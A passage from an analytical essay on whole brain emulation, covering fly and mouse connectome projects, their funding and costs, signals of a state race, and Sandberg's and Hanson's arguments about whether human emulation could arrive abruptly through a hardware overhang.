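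In the United States, public funding for the field was falling. The BRAIN Initiative, a National Institutes of Health programme that paid for much of FlyWire, had a budget of $680 million in the 2023 fiscal year, $402 million in 2024 and $321 million in 2025. Only the 2025 budget came after the FlyWire map, and even that cut followed from a 2016 law, in which Congress gave the initiative ten years of extra money that would peak and then taper. Congress could have replaced the lost money in 2025 if it had seen the fly brain map as the start of a race, but it allowed the planned decline to continue.

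One of FlyWire's funders was IARPA, which pays for research on behalf of the American intelligence services. It supported the Princeton group through a project on mouse cortex that began in 2016. This is a sign of official interest in brain wiring, but the project began eight years before the fly map, so the map can't have prompted it.

Andregg's announcement did use the language of rivalry, but the rival was artificial intelligence. Andregg argued that uploaded people could think fast enough to keep up with a superintelligence, and that emulation would therefore let humans flourish alongside one. This is a company's pitch, but a defence ministry worried about another country's AI could make nearly the same argument.

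One government's praise, another's planned cut and an intelligence agency's earlier interest do not look like a state race. But a press release and a budget line give little idea of what defence officials think, and a classified programme would appear in neither.

### What an informed official could have concluded

If a minister had watched Eon's video and asked a scientific adviser whether to worry, the adviser could have started with the progress in mapping. In 1986 biologists could map 302 neurons, and forty years later they could map a brain and nerve cord with more than 160,000, with imaging taking a little over a year. That is a real warning about scanning and tracing. But the half-hour of human checking each neuron needed was still an obstacle, and the adviser would have wanted to know how fast that time was falling.

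Modelling showed that, in a few well-understood circuits, wiring predicted more than research on the worm had suggested. Forecasts for a full fly emulation varied, and Preserving Hope reports that much of the fly research community had thought it was probably decades away. A minister might reasonably have asked for another briefing in a year. There was no case for a crash programme, especially one aimed at a rival, since the rival could download the same maps.

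The adviser would also have had to address the video. Eon said that it wanted to emulate a mouse brain within two years, and a minister who believed in the uploaded fly might have believed that too. Someone who learns that the emulated brain did little to control the fly could just as easily make the opposite mistake and ignore the next upload claim. After a summer of flies playing video games, the next important announcement will also be harder to pick out.

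The number of people working on brain emulation would be a steadier sign of a race than headlines. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work on it directly, so a government that decided to hurry would have to hire a noticeable share of them or train many more. To judge the science, an adviser could ask whether a model predicts recordings its builders never used, and whether its code is public. The result to watch for would be a simulated male fly whose own nerve cord moves its legs, and which falls over when someone shuffles the connections.

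## The mouse: a cubic millimetre mapped and a whole brain planned

A mouse has about 70 million neurons, some 500 times as many as a fruit fly. It also has a cortex, the layered outer sheet of the brain that mammals use for seeing, planning and much else. In April 2025, after years of funding from an American intelligence agency, researchers published a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, about the size of a grain of sand. No one has yet mapped a whole mouse brain in the same detail, but several groups plan to.

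### One mouse, three laboratories

In 1979 Francis Crick said neuroscientists should not bother asking for things like the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain tissue and the firing of all its neurons. The MICrONS project (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks) set out to get roughly that. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes how the project went about it.

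The work began at Baylor College of Medicine in Houston, with a mouse whose excitatory neurons carried a protein that glows when they are active. The mouse stood on a treadmill with its head held still and watched film clips, sports videos and computer-generated scenes while a microscope recorded its visual cortex. The 14 sessions, each about 84 minutes long, took place over a week and covered roughly 76,000 neurons, though never all at once. The glow tracks calcium inside a cell, which is a slow and indirect sign of the cell's spikes.

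Baylor then shipped the mouse to the Allen Institute in Seattle. Technicians there removed the same piece of cortex and cut it into almost 28,000 slices, each 40 nanometres thick. The cutting took 12 days. People watched the machine in shifts around the clock, because losing several slices in a row would have prevented them from following neurons across the gap. Five electron microscopes photographed the slices for about six months and produced two petabytes (two million gigabytes) of images.

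A group at Princeton aligned the images and used software to trace the cells. The block contains more than 200,000 cells, including those that aren't neurons, and the software found 524 million synapses. About 4 percent of the synapses it marked aren't real, and it missed about 11 percent of the real ones. That is better than the software behind the male fly map did. Experts matched more than 15,000 of the traced neurons by hand to neurons recorded with the Baylor microscope. Researchers can look up what each matched neuron responded to and what it was wired to.

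Automated tracing worked well for dendrites, the branches that receive signals, but it often left axons, the long thin fibres that send signals, in pieces. By September 2024, people and error-correcting programs had made more than a million corrections. Even so, someone had checked the axons of only 1,433 neurons, under 2 percent of the 84,035 the team had separated from their neighbours, and not all of those axons were complete.

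A full-time proofreader can make 400 to 600 corrections to axons in a week, and an axon typically needs between 100 and 1,000. At that pace, checking the rest would take between 300 and 4,500 person-years. The images, traced pieces and synapses for the cubic millimetre are all online, but, unlike for the fly, there is no finished public list of which neuron connects to which.

### The intelligence agency came first

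IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, held a meeting for possible applicants in July 2014 and invited proposals the following January. According to IARPA's *MICrONS*, the programme would help intelligence work by reverse-engineering the brain's algorithms to narrow the gap between human analysts and automatic pattern recognition. Jacob Vogelstein, who managed the programme, said in Scientific American's *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"* that an agency might have one picture of an object, or a record of one cyber attack, and want software that could recognise the next one. He did not mention running a copy of a brain.

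The April 2025 papers can't have triggered the American interest that led to their funding. Rival states also had nine years' notice of the programme and four years' access to the data before the papers came out. The Allen Institute announced its $18.7 million contract in March 2016, and GeekWire reported in 2021 that the map was free to browse online.

The successor programme doesn't fit the idea of a trigger either. In 2023, two years before the MICrONS papers, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) launched BRAIN CONNECTS, which aims to produce a complete wiring diagram of the mouse brain. NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience* says that the programme grew from MICrONS, but NIH was helping to fund that work and had little need for a public release to learn about it. *The mind of a mouse* (Abbott, Bock and colleagues, 2020) notes that NIH's advisers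 had already called a whole mouse connectome a transformative project.

Publication might still have strengthened an existing interest. David Markowitz, a former manager of the programme at IARPA, told Lab Manager that the result "sets the stage for future scaling to the whole brain level". But IARPA names no successor programme, and it got modest returns for its money. It reports a first proof in 2019 that an algorithm informed by the brain could beat the best existing ones, and later some pattern-recognition software that handled noise better. The mathematician David Mumford had admired the mapping plan in 2016 but doubted that its findings would carry over to artificial neural networks. A foreign agency studying the results would have found little it urgently needed to copy.

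The programme cost about $100 million, according to GeekWire, and involved more than 150 researchers. That total also covered two other teams and the work on algorithms, so this one map cost less. IARPA planned from the start to publish the data, which is hard to reconcile with a race. MICrONS is good evidence that an intelligence agency will pay to map a brain, but IARPA did so to get better software for analysts.

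### What a whole mouse brain would cost

The standard estimate for mapping a whole mouse brain comes from *Scaling up connectomics*, a 2023 report by Wellcome, a large British medical charity. It recommends a whole mouse connectome as a goal for the next 10 to 15 years. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Proofreading would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) adapts the same estimate and includes the step between imaging and proofreading, in which computers align the images and trace the neurons.

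| Step | Wellcome's estimate | What newer methods might do |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $200–300 million over five years | Cut the cost to about a tenth |
| Aligning and tracing | $400 million a year for two years | Cut the cost of tracing 10- to 100-fold |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion over 7 to 15 years | Cut the human work about 80-fold |

Payne puts proofreading at more than 95 percent of the total, but the figures in the table give 86 to 95 percent, depending on which end of the range is right. Wellcome estimates the labour at about 100,000 person-years.

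Even the imaging figure depends on faster microscopes than MICrONS had. A whole mouse brain is about 500 times the size of the MICrONS block, which five microscopes took half a year to image. Twenty such microscopes would need more than sixty years to image the whole brain, so Wellcome's five-year schedule requires each microscope to work about twelve times as fast. That is plausible, since some newer electron microscopes scan with many beams at once.

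The proofreading figure may be too low. Wellcome's 100,000 person-years come to about two and a half hours for each of the mouse's 70 million neurons. Schons writes that a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more and cost about $1,000. For 70 million neurons, that comes to $70 billion and more than 1.5 million person-years. Neurons that take 40 hours may be unusually large, or Wellcome may have assumed less thorough checking. Either way, the project is infeasible if people have to check most of the axons by hand.

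### Fewer proofreaders

Automated checking can reduce this work. In May 2025 Google Research released PATHFINDER, a program trained on thousands of human-checked neurons to recognise the shape of a real one, including how it branches and bends. PATHFINDER scores each proposed join between two traced fragments by how plausible the resulting neuron would be, and rejects the implausible joins. Schons reports that this cuts human proofreading about 80-fold.

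If that saving held across a whole brain, Wellcome's $7 billion to $21 billion would become roughly $90 million to $260 million, about the same as the imaging. Aligning and tracing would then be the largest item, and the total would be a little over $1 billion. The labour is harder to pin down:

- Wellcome's 100,000 person-years, cut 80-fold, leave 1,250.
- Schons also gives PATHFINDER's speed as 67,200 cubic microns an hour. If each of those is an hour of one person's time, a mouse brain needs about 4,000 person-years.
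- Forty hours per neuron, cut 80-fold, leaves nearly 20,000.

The lowest of these estimates works out to 250 people working for five years, and the highest to about 4,000. A large research institute could manage the first, but the second would still be a national project. Nobody will know which estimate is closer until someone proofreads a much larger volume, containing many kinds of neuron, to a fixed standard.

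Another approach makes neurons easier to tell apart. Expansion microscopy soaks brain tissue in a polymer like the absorbent material in nappies, which swells and stretches the tissue to as much as twenty times its normal size. An ordinary light microscope can then show details that used to require an electron microscope. E11 Bio, the non-profit company where Payne works, combines this with protein barcodes. It genetically alters neurons so that each makes a random selection of small protein tags, which show up as colours. Two fragments with the same combination of colours probably belong to the same neuron.

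If a neuron can either have or lack each of n tags, there are 2ⁿ possible barcodes. E11 Bio showed 18 tags in part of a mouse's hippocampus, a region involved in memory, which gives 262,144 combinations. That is plenty for telling two neighbouring fibres apart, but too few to give every neuron in a mouse its own barcode. If all combinations were equally common, about 36 tags would leave only one neuron in a thousand sharing its barcode with another. Some combinations are bound to be more common than others, so the number needed would be higher.

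E11 Bio said in December 2024 that it expected a whole mouse connectome to be possible within five years, and Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* gives the company's target cost as $100 million. E11 Bio's plan requires the volume it can image to grow about tenfold every year. Schons, who once thought brain emulation absurd, now finds a price of about $100 million believable, though the same essay later puts the cost of a first mouse connectome in the low hundreds of millions. These forecasts come from people who want the project to happen, and E11 Bio relies on grants for it. Still, the costs they forecast are about a hundredth of the 2023 estimate.

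A fall in cost of that size would also change who could map a mouse brain. At $10 billion or $20 billion, only a rich state or a coalition of funders could do it, but at $100 million, a single billionaire or a mid-sized research ministry could.

### Who is working towards it

BRAIN CONNECTS has the most explicit goal. According to Schons, it aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. Its flagship, a pair of projects led from Harvard, was to image ten cubic millimetres in and around the hippocampus. Capon (2023) reported in *Documenting the mammalian brain using machine learning* that the team expected to collect 50 terabytes of images a day and 10,000 terabytes in all. A whole mouse brain would produce about 50 times as much, which would take 27 years to collect at the same daily rate.

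Google Research joined as a partner, as did the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which had tested the MICrONS teams' work for IARPA. Much of the expertise that an intelligence agency had paid for thus moved into a health programme. Google Research compared the work to the early days of the Human Genome Project, when scientists sequenced a small part of the genome while they improved their machines.

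In spring 2025, within weeks of the MICrONS papers, the Trump administration cancelled both Harvard grants, which had provided more than $4 million the year before. The Transmitter's *Multisite connectome teams lose federal funding as result of Harvard cuts* reported that Harvard and Princeton were already building new electron microscopes for the project. The cancellations were part of a wider dispute between the administration and Harvard, and the officials may not have known what the grants were for. But someone in government who saw mouse connectomics as a contest with China would have had good reason to ask for an exemption. The teams looked for bridge funding and asked whether another university could take over the grant.

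The wider BRAIN Initiative's budget has since risen, from $321 million in 2025 to roughly $425 million in 2026. According to Granted AI, a company that helps researchers find grants, $195 million of the 2026 budget came from the 2016 law that had also caused the earlier decline, and the regular budget grew by only $4 million. Congress had scheduled the increase a decade in advance, so it is no better evidence of a race than the decline was. The law's funding ran out with the 2026 fiscal year. The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* reported that supporters had asked Congress to make up the difference.

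The Transmitter's *BRAIN Initiative researchers 'dream big' amid shifts in leadership, funding* lists the initiative's four priorities for the next decade: joining up its databases, treating faulty brain circuits, studying the human brain, and research that links neuroscience with AI. A whole mouse map isn't one of the four, and BRAIN CONNECTS appears only as one of the projects whose data need joining up.

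Some of the people best qualified to map a whole mouse brain have chosen other work. Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the 21 million images behind the FlyWire map, does not want to find another "Mount Everest" to map. He now leads a $19 million effort at the University of Vermont, which The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) describes as a service that will image many small samples for biologists who lack the equipment.

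In Britain, the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge plans to map several insect brains, a complete vertebrate brain and some regions of the mouse brain. Wellcome made an award to the project in 2024. In its proposal, in UKRI's *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology*, the laboratory cites a "time-critical opportunity to regain the UK's leadership" and asks for the country's first multibeam electron microscope. Scientists often appeal to national pride when they ask for expensive equipment, so the phrase is weak evidence of how ministers think, but it does give any minister who wants one a ready argument about falling behind.

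China has put its effort into primates. In July 2025 Xinhua's *Chinese-led international team releases landmark findings on mesoscale brain mapping research* announced ten papers mapping the brains of several species. Mesoscale maps show individual cells and the routes of their fibres but not the synapses, so they are too coarse to serve as a connectome. That September Chinese scientists launched an international consortium to map primate brains, including the human one. In Science's *China launches ambitious collaboration to map primate brains*, Muming Poo, a leader of both projects, said that imaging centres in Suzhou, Hainan and Shenzhen give China an advantage.

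The consortium came five months after the MICrONS papers, but assembling three imaging centres and an international membership takes much longer than that. Its members include scientists from Germany and the United States. Poo is plainly competing for prestige, but a state that feared losing a race to emulate the brain would be unlikely to invite its rival's neuroscientists to join.

None of these programmes has the money to map a whole mouse brain. Nor does Eon Systems, which hopes to emulate one within two years. It raised $3.5 million in the seed round that Untapped Ventures announced, less than 2 percent of Wellcome's lowest estimate for imaging alone. The investor's announcement also refers to the "recent completion of a mouse brain map", although no such map has been completed.

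### What a finished map would contain

A whole-brain map would fix the worst defect of the cubic-millimetre map, which is that most long fibres extend beyond it. In an example from Bae and colleagues, one neuron makes 1,412 synapses onto other cells inside the block, but about a quarter of them land on fragments that the software could not connect to any cell body. The neuron also receives many signals from outside the block, which nobody can trace to their source. A whole-brain map would include both ends of every fibre, so researchers could in principle follow a signal from the eye through the cortex to the muscles that turn the head.

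A map of the whole mouse brain would also be the first complete map of any mammal's brain, and it would show that scanning and proofreading work at a scale of hundreds of cubic millimetres. That would be an advance towards a human map, although the Allen Institute thinks electron microscopy will never work for a whole human brain.

Like the worm and fly maps, this one would lack reliable values for w, τ and θ. It also would not show how synapses change as the animal learns, which matters more in a mouse than in a fly. The map would describe a single mouse, so without a second one a modeller could not tell which wiring all mice share and which came from that animal's life.

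Wellcome's report similarly says that to get the full benefit from a map of the whole mouse brain, researchers would also need many smaller maps of tissue in which they had recorded the neurons' activity or labelled their molecules. Expansion microscopy may help, because the swollen tissue can take up dyes that mark receptors, ion channels and cell types. A map made this way would give modellers more clues about w and θ than one made with an electron microscope.

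Using the wiring and recordings from MICrONS, *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* found that neurons that respond to similar things are more likely to connect, both within a cortical area and between areas. Wiring therefore carries information about function, which is useful to a modeller. But the finding is a tendency across thousands of pairs of neurons and can't predict how a particular neuron will behave.

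*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes the most successful model of the same tissue, a neural network that learned from recordings of the mouse's neural responses to videos and could then predict responses to other kinds of image. The researchers compared the model with the wiring only afterwards. By the definitions used earlier, it is a very good simulation, and it shows that predicting the activity of a piece of cortex doesn't require reproducing how the cortex works.

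Recordings on that scale aren't available for the rest of the brain. Today's best optical methods record about a million mouse neurons 20 times a second. Schons calculates that capturing every neuron's spikes would take 14 billion measurements a second, 700 times as many as those methods make. Much of the brain also lies too deep for light to reach. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* concludes that mouse modellers will probably have to extrapolate from partial recordings.

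### Why a working mouse would be a stronger signal

Suppose that an analyst thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that scientists know how to turn a mammal's wiring into a working brain model. Call that hypothesis M. When new evidence E arrives, the analyst should multiply the odds on M by

P(E | M) / P(E | not M)

which is how much likelier the evidence is if M is true. A finished map gets a ratio close to 1. Laboratories would make one for medical research whether or not anyone knew how to model it, so the analyst's estimate should stay near one in ten.

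A mouse emulation that passed strict tests would be very unlikely unless M were true. If it were 50 times as likely with M true as with M false, a ratio chosen only for illustration, the odds of M would rise from 1:9 to 50:9, and the estimate would rise from 10 percent to about 85 percent. The analyst could be badly wrong about the ratio and still have good reason to call a meeting.

A mouse emulation would be even more informative because of how researchers would have to build it. They can't record all of a mouse's neurons, so they would have to infer most of the missing values from the structure and chemistry of dead tissue. Human emulation would depend on the same skill, because researchers won't put glowing proteins throughout a living person's brain to record its neurons. A worm or fly emulation could succeed without that skill, by recording nearly everything.

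Such a model would also spread easily. Schons estimates that a very simple simulation of a mouse brain would run on about 20 graphics processors, which many university departments could afford. An emulation would probably need more, but if its builders published it, dozens of governments could be running copies within weeks. The first one would be expensive to build, however. Schons guesses that a convincing mouse emulation would cost $1 billion and arrive some time in the 2030s, but allows that it could cost ten times as much and take ten years longer.

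All this depends on the tests being stricter than those Eon's fly faced. An emulated mouse should learn a new maze in about as many attempts as living mice need, and switching off part of its brain should have the same effect as it does in living mice.

A useful sign could come much earlier and more cheaply. The public MICrONS data include both the wiring and the recordings for thousands of the same neurons. Someone could build a model from the wiring alone and test how well it predicts the recordings. One difficulty is that the modeller would have to supply the signals that enter the block from outside. But a good result would be the first evidence from a mammal that M might be true.

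### What outsiders could watch

A whole-mouse project on the scale of Wellcome's estimate would be hard to hide. The 100,000 person-years of proofreading would require 10,000 people working full time for ten years. Wellcome expects only a handful of centres in the world to do the imaging, and the few companies that make the fastest electron microscopes would notice an order for 20 of them. The images would fill about 500 petabytes, and Payne estimates that keeping them in commercial cloud storage would cost more than $1 billion.

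Much of the funding would also be publicly documented. American health grants are listed in a searchable database, NIH RePORTER. The BRAIN CONNECTS funding notice, reposted by NJIT, a university in New Jersey, refers applicants to it for existing awards. The notice also requires mouse projects to demonstrate that they can trace both local and long-distance connections down to the synapse. IARPA published its call for proposals, and the Cambridge laboratory's request for a microscope is on a government website.

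Cheaper methods would weaken nearly all of these signs. Automated proofreading could shrink a workforce of 10,000 to a few hundred. Expansion microscopy replaces rare electron microscopes with light microscopes, which are common in biology. Payne wants software to compress the images as they arrive, so nobody has to store the raw data. A $100 million project of this kind would look like an ordinary well-funded institute. These changes would therefore make it easier for more countries to map a mouse brain, but harder for them to keep track of each other's work.

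Modelling would be the least visible part, because it needs only a small group of specialists, a modest number of processors and data that anyone can download.

Data releases are the best indicator of how the open projects are doing. The MICrONS team publishes its corrections every quarter, so an outsider can count how many neurons have checked axons and how quickly that number is growing. If the count jumped from the low thousands to the tens of thousands without a matching rise in staff, automated proofreading would be working on real cortex. A well-equipped imaging centre that had always shared its data and suddenly stopped would also raise questions, though outsiders could not easily tell whether it had just lost its grant.

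## Why emulation might arrive abruptly

A working mouse would give governments time to act only if a human emulation came well after it, and it might not. Emulating a human brain takes scanning, modelling and computing together, so it has to wait for the slowest of them. If T_scan, T_model and T_comp are the years in which each becomes good enough for a human brain, emulation arrives in the year

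T = max(T_scan, T_model, T_comp)

The limiting technology, the last to be ready, sets the date of human emulation and largely determines how much warning there is. Researchers who lack only computing power can still emulate small brains, and those whose microscopes are too slow for a human brain can still scan a fly's. But researchers who don't know how to turn a scan into a working model can't emulate even a small brain. If one modelling method suits all brains, working animal emulations start to appear at T_model, giving T − T_model years of warning.

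### Two invented timelines

Suppose that scanning and modelling are both good enough for a human brain by 2045, but computing isn't until 2060. Suppose also that the cost of computing halves every 18 months, and that a brain needs computing power in proportion to its number of neurons. The cost halves ten times in those fifteen years, so a project that can afford to emulate a human brain in 2060 could afford a brain about a thousandth of the size in 2045, which is roughly a mouse's. Marmosets and macaques, with about 600 million and 6 billion neurons, follow at intervals of about five years.

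Suppose scanning and computing are ready by 2045, but modelling takes until 2060. For fifteen years, laboratories have complete scans of worms, flies, mice and people, and computers powerful enough to run the models, but the models don't work because nobody can fill in the missing values of w, τ and θ. Then someone works out how to infer those values from preserved tissue, and the same method works on every scan in storage.

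| Year | If computing comes last | If modelling comes last |
|---|---|---|
| 2045 | A working mouse | Complete scans, no working animal |
| 2050 | A working marmoset | Complete scans, no working animal |
| 2055 | A working macaque | Complete scans, no working animal |
| 2060 | A working human | Worm, fly, mouse and human, perhaps within months |

By 2055, an intelligence analyst in the second timeline would have good reason to lose interest in the field. It would look much as worm research has since 1986, with a finished map but no working emulation.

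If scanning came last, events would look more like the first timeline, because smaller brains could be scanned sooner. In a 2011 debate at the trading firm Jane Street, Hanson said this order was also less threatening because a large consortium would probably form to pay for a human scan once one became just about affordable. He expected more disruption if modelling came last, because it is much harder to tell when modelling will be finished.

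### Sandberg's 100,000 scenarios

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, put rough numbers on this argument. A Monte Carlo model picks values for the uncertain quantities at random, works out the result, and repeats the process many times to see how the results spread. Each of Sandberg's 100,000 runs went roughly like this:

1. Pick the level of detail an emulation needs, centred on detailed models of the neurons' electrical behaviour, and calculate the computing power required.
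2. Pick a budget for computing between $1 million and $1 billion.
3. Draw a future path for the price of computing, by fitting an S-shaped curve to a random sample of past data, and find the year in which the budget buys enough.
4. Pick a year within the next three decades when industrial-scale work on brain scanning begins. Success takes about ten years from then, with a standard deviation of ten.
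5. Pick a date for modelling, counted from the same starting year but with a standard deviation of thirty years.
6. Take the latest of the three dates.

When Sandberg used figures on past computing costs collected by Koh and Magee, the median arrival date was 2064, and only 2.4 percent of arrivals came before 2040. He also tried an older set of figures from the economist William Nordhaus, and then an exponential curve that never levels off.

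| Assumption about computing | Median arrival | Middle half of arrivals | Which technology came last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Magee's data | 2064 | 2053–2080 | Computing 56%, scanning 8%, modelling 35% |
| Nordhaus's data | 2059 | 2047–2074 | Computing 32%, scanning 17%, modelling 51% |
| Exponential growth | 2115 | 2101–2129 | Mostly computing |

The exponential curve gives the latest dates because it follows the long-run trend in computing and misses the faster growth after 2000. The dates in the first two rows exclude runs in which computing never became good enough, which were 20 percent of runs with the first dataset and 51 percent with the second. Many runs with slow computing never produced an emulation and so were not counted, which probably helps to explain why modelling comes last more often with Nordhaus's data.

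Using a different history of computer prices therefore raised the chance of the surprise scenario from one in three to one in two, with no change in the assumptions about brains. Sandberg says that the shares depend heavily on the model and that its inputs are largely his own guesses. The date for modelling is the least certain input, because forecasters usually look at how long similar projects took, and Sandberg doubts that anyone will know which projects are similar until the problem is nearly solved.

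The shares also don't show how long a warning would last. A run in which computing is ready a month after modelling counts as one where computing came last, but it gives only a month's warning. So even if Sandberg's first set of guesses were exactly right, the chance of a long warning would be below 56 percent, unless enough of the runs limited by scanning also gave long warnings.

I would trust the model's structure more than its dates. Under the model, someone can be fairly optimistic about computing and agnostic about neuroscience and still face a large chance of a surprise, which need not be distant. Runs limited by modelling or scanning tended to produce emulations earlier than runs limited by computing, though that is partly because Sandberg assumed serious research would begin within thirty years.

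### A thousand emulations for the price of one

Computers keep getting cheaper while modellers are stuck. In the second timeline, suppose the hardware for one human emulation costs $1 million in 2045. By 2060, after the cost has halved ten times, $1 million buys enough hardware for about a thousand emulations. This surplus computing power, already available when the first emulation works, is called a hardware overhang.

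Sandberg measured abruptness as the number of emulations that $1 million could run on the day emulation arrived. He chose $1 million as roughly the price at which an emulation starts to compete with a human worker. When computing was the last requirement to be met, the number was always between 0.001 and 1, because running one emulation took a project's whole budget of $1 million to $1 billion. When scanning or modelling came last, there was no such ceiling. The most typical results were below 1,000, but the top quarter reached several billion and the top tenth reached 10¹⁶.

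Those last figures describe cases where the brain is unexpectedly simple and computing has improved enormously before anyone finds out. Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take them, and a government planner can probably ignore them. A figure of a thousand would be enough to worry about. A state with $1 billion could run a million copies of its first emulated engineer. It could also use some of the surplus to run fewer copies faster, to the extent that a brain's work can be divided among processors.

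The timeline with the least warning therefore also gives the biggest advantage to whoever is first, and both result from the same fifteen-year wait. If modelling comes last, nobody has seen a working animal emulation beforehand, and the winner can start with a whole workforce of human emulations. If computing comes last, rivals have watched monkey emulations run for years, and the winner gets a single expensive human emulation that may be slower than a person.

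In most of Sandberg's runs, the first emulation used far more power than a living brain, and in some it used more than the whole world generates. A project using that much power would be hard to miss. But in runs where modelling came last, and late, computers had often become so efficient that an emulation needed very little power, so satellite images would show no unusual power lines.

### Two more arguments for a jump

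The limiting-technology argument is about dates. There are two other arguments that emulation would arrive abruptly even if all three technologies improved smoothly. Both depend on what happens in the final step.

Hanson made one argument for an abrupt arrival in the Jane Street debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who expected a single AI project to race ahead of everyone else. Hanson thought this unlikely because most innovation comes from many small improvements that leak between teams, but he agreed that emulation could be an exception. An emulation that is almost right doesn't work, Hanson argued, while one that is right works as well as a person and can be copied at once. Getting it right would be like cracking the code of an alien signal that had sounded like noise, and then getting all the aliens' technical secrets.

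Yudkowsky compared emulating a brain to dialling a telephone number, since getting 90 percent of the digits right doesn't connect you to 90 percent of the person. He thought laboratories all over the world might have very similar equipment, but the one that had put in an extra year of work would have a human emulation while the others had nothing. Hanson accepted that emulation would work only past some threshold, but thought crossing it first would give a team great economic power only if computing was already cheap. In 2011 he expected that computing would still be expensive.

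How sharp the threshold is depends on which part of the brain model is wrong. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* points out that people who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak, whereas small chemical changes, such as those caused by sedatives or lack of sleep, disrupt learning and memory. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for how its synapses change might therefore still be coherent but impaired, and drift away from the original, much as a person changes under long-term medication.

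The other argument came up in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion of a book by Nick Bostrom. Katja Grace, who led the group, observed that technology nearly always improves gradually, because inventors have to work out each improvement for themselves. Emulation would be different because evolution has already designed the brain. Engineers who copied it would get language, planning and common sense together, without having to invent any of them. Grace imagined an advanced civilisation that kept its nanotechnology in a locked room nearby. Humans might get a little better at picking locks every year, but they would have no nanotechnology until they opened the door.

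I find this the better of the two arguments because it can hold even if a nearly correct emulation is useful. It requires only that the methods for copying a brain be much less valuable than the brain, which seems true so far. A worm connectome has been useful to worm biologists, but nobody has made a fortune from it.

Other members of the group looked for precedents. One mentioned Nimbus, a cipher whose designer believed that breaking it would take about 2¹²⁸ steps. A cryptographer broke it in about 2¹⁰. But the same member noted that this rarely happens to ciphers that have been public for a long time, and Nimbus had been public for less than a year. Even if long scrutiny makes a sudden break less likely, the problem of emulating a brain hasn't received much of it. Scientists have studied neurons for more than a century, but very few of them have been trying to emulate one.

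### The case for seeing it coming

The obvious objection to an abrupt arrival is that brain data come in pieces. Microscopes improve separately in cost, speed and resolution. Some types of neuron are common and easy to study, while others are rare or deep in the brain. Fast electrical signals are much easier to measure than the slow chemical changes behind learning. It is hard to imagine researchers learning nothing useful for decades and then learning everything in a week. Someone should be able to emulate a small part of a human brain long before anyone can emulate a whole one, and others would be able to see that partial emulation.

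The AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued that someone usually makes a bad version of something before anyone makes a good one. Issawiki's *Discontinuities in usefulness of whole brain emulation technology* asks whether this also holds for emulation, despite what Hanson conceded to Yudkowsky. Fruit fly research suggests that it does, at least at the level of circuits. Shiu's model used one crude constant for every synapse strength and still predicted which neurons would make a fly feed, so nearly right models don't always produce noise.

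Modelling may also improve in stages that an outsider could recognise. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* divides the problem by timescale. Signals pass between neurons in milliseconds, synapses weaken and recover over seconds, lasting changes in their strength take minutes to hours, and new connections form over days and weeks. Each of these processes is harder to model than the one before. An emulation that reproduced only the signalling correctly might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not form a new memory. One that behaved plausibly for an afternoon would be a clear advance, and one that could learn a job over several weeks would be close to what a government might want.

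Zanichelli and colleagues also describe progress piece by piece. They scored existing brain models from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions, and none did well on all of them. Judging by their definitions, the dimensions might range from the accuracy of the wiring to the chemicals that change how whole circuits behave. An analyst could learn more by following scores like these from year to year than by waiting for someone to announce an upload.

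There is some official support for this optimism. RAND, an American research organisation that often advises the government, published a review of AI forecasting in 2026. In it, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, say that emulation has clearer measurable milestones than AI, where a benchmark score may say little about real ability. Their two examples are scanning resolution and simulation speed. (They also give 2064 as the date by which emulation has an even chance of arriving, but credit it to the 2008 roadmap instead of Sandberg's later model.)

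The examples weaken the point a little, because scanning resolution and simulation speed measure progress in scanning and computing, the two technologies that would give plenty of warning anyway. Modelling is the one that could cause a surprise, and it has no agreed unit of measurement. A faster computer would have sped up Fudan's simulation of 86 billion neurons without making its largely invented wiring any more accurate.

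Partial emulations also serve as a warning only if people can see them. An audience member at Jane Street suggested that researchers have good reasons to release partial results, which should make progress toward a breakthrough more gradual. Yudkowsky replied, to laughter, that his own institute planned to keep its best ideas private and hoped that everyone else would publish. A state that thought it was close to a breakthrough might also want to keep its work private.

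On balance, the reply makes a complete surprise unlikely, but the gap between emulating a mouse brain and a human one could still be short. The second timeline is weak because it assumes that one discovery would make every brain possible to emulate at once. A worm's smooth voltages and a fly's spikes call for different equations, so the worm, the fly and the mouse will probably be emulated at different times. Mouse and human neurons have much more in common, so researchers who could emulate a mouse brain might need little new science to emulate a human one. That final gap would concern a defence ministry most.

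### Sooner, later or in the open

If a long wait for modelling builds up an overhang, a government that slowed modelling research to gain time could make emulation arrive more abruptly. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) similarly argue in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that emulation is broadly safer if it happens sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. Delay would still help if governments used the time to agree on rules, but the overhang would grow either way.

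Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because the first emulations would then include more people. They were concerned with how many minds the first emulations would come from, whereas Hanson's seemingly conflicting view, that modelling is the worst technology to have last, was about the danger of surprise. Sandberg had raised the same issue in the Monte Carlo paper, which warns that if scanning comes last, a few brains may serve as templates for many copies.

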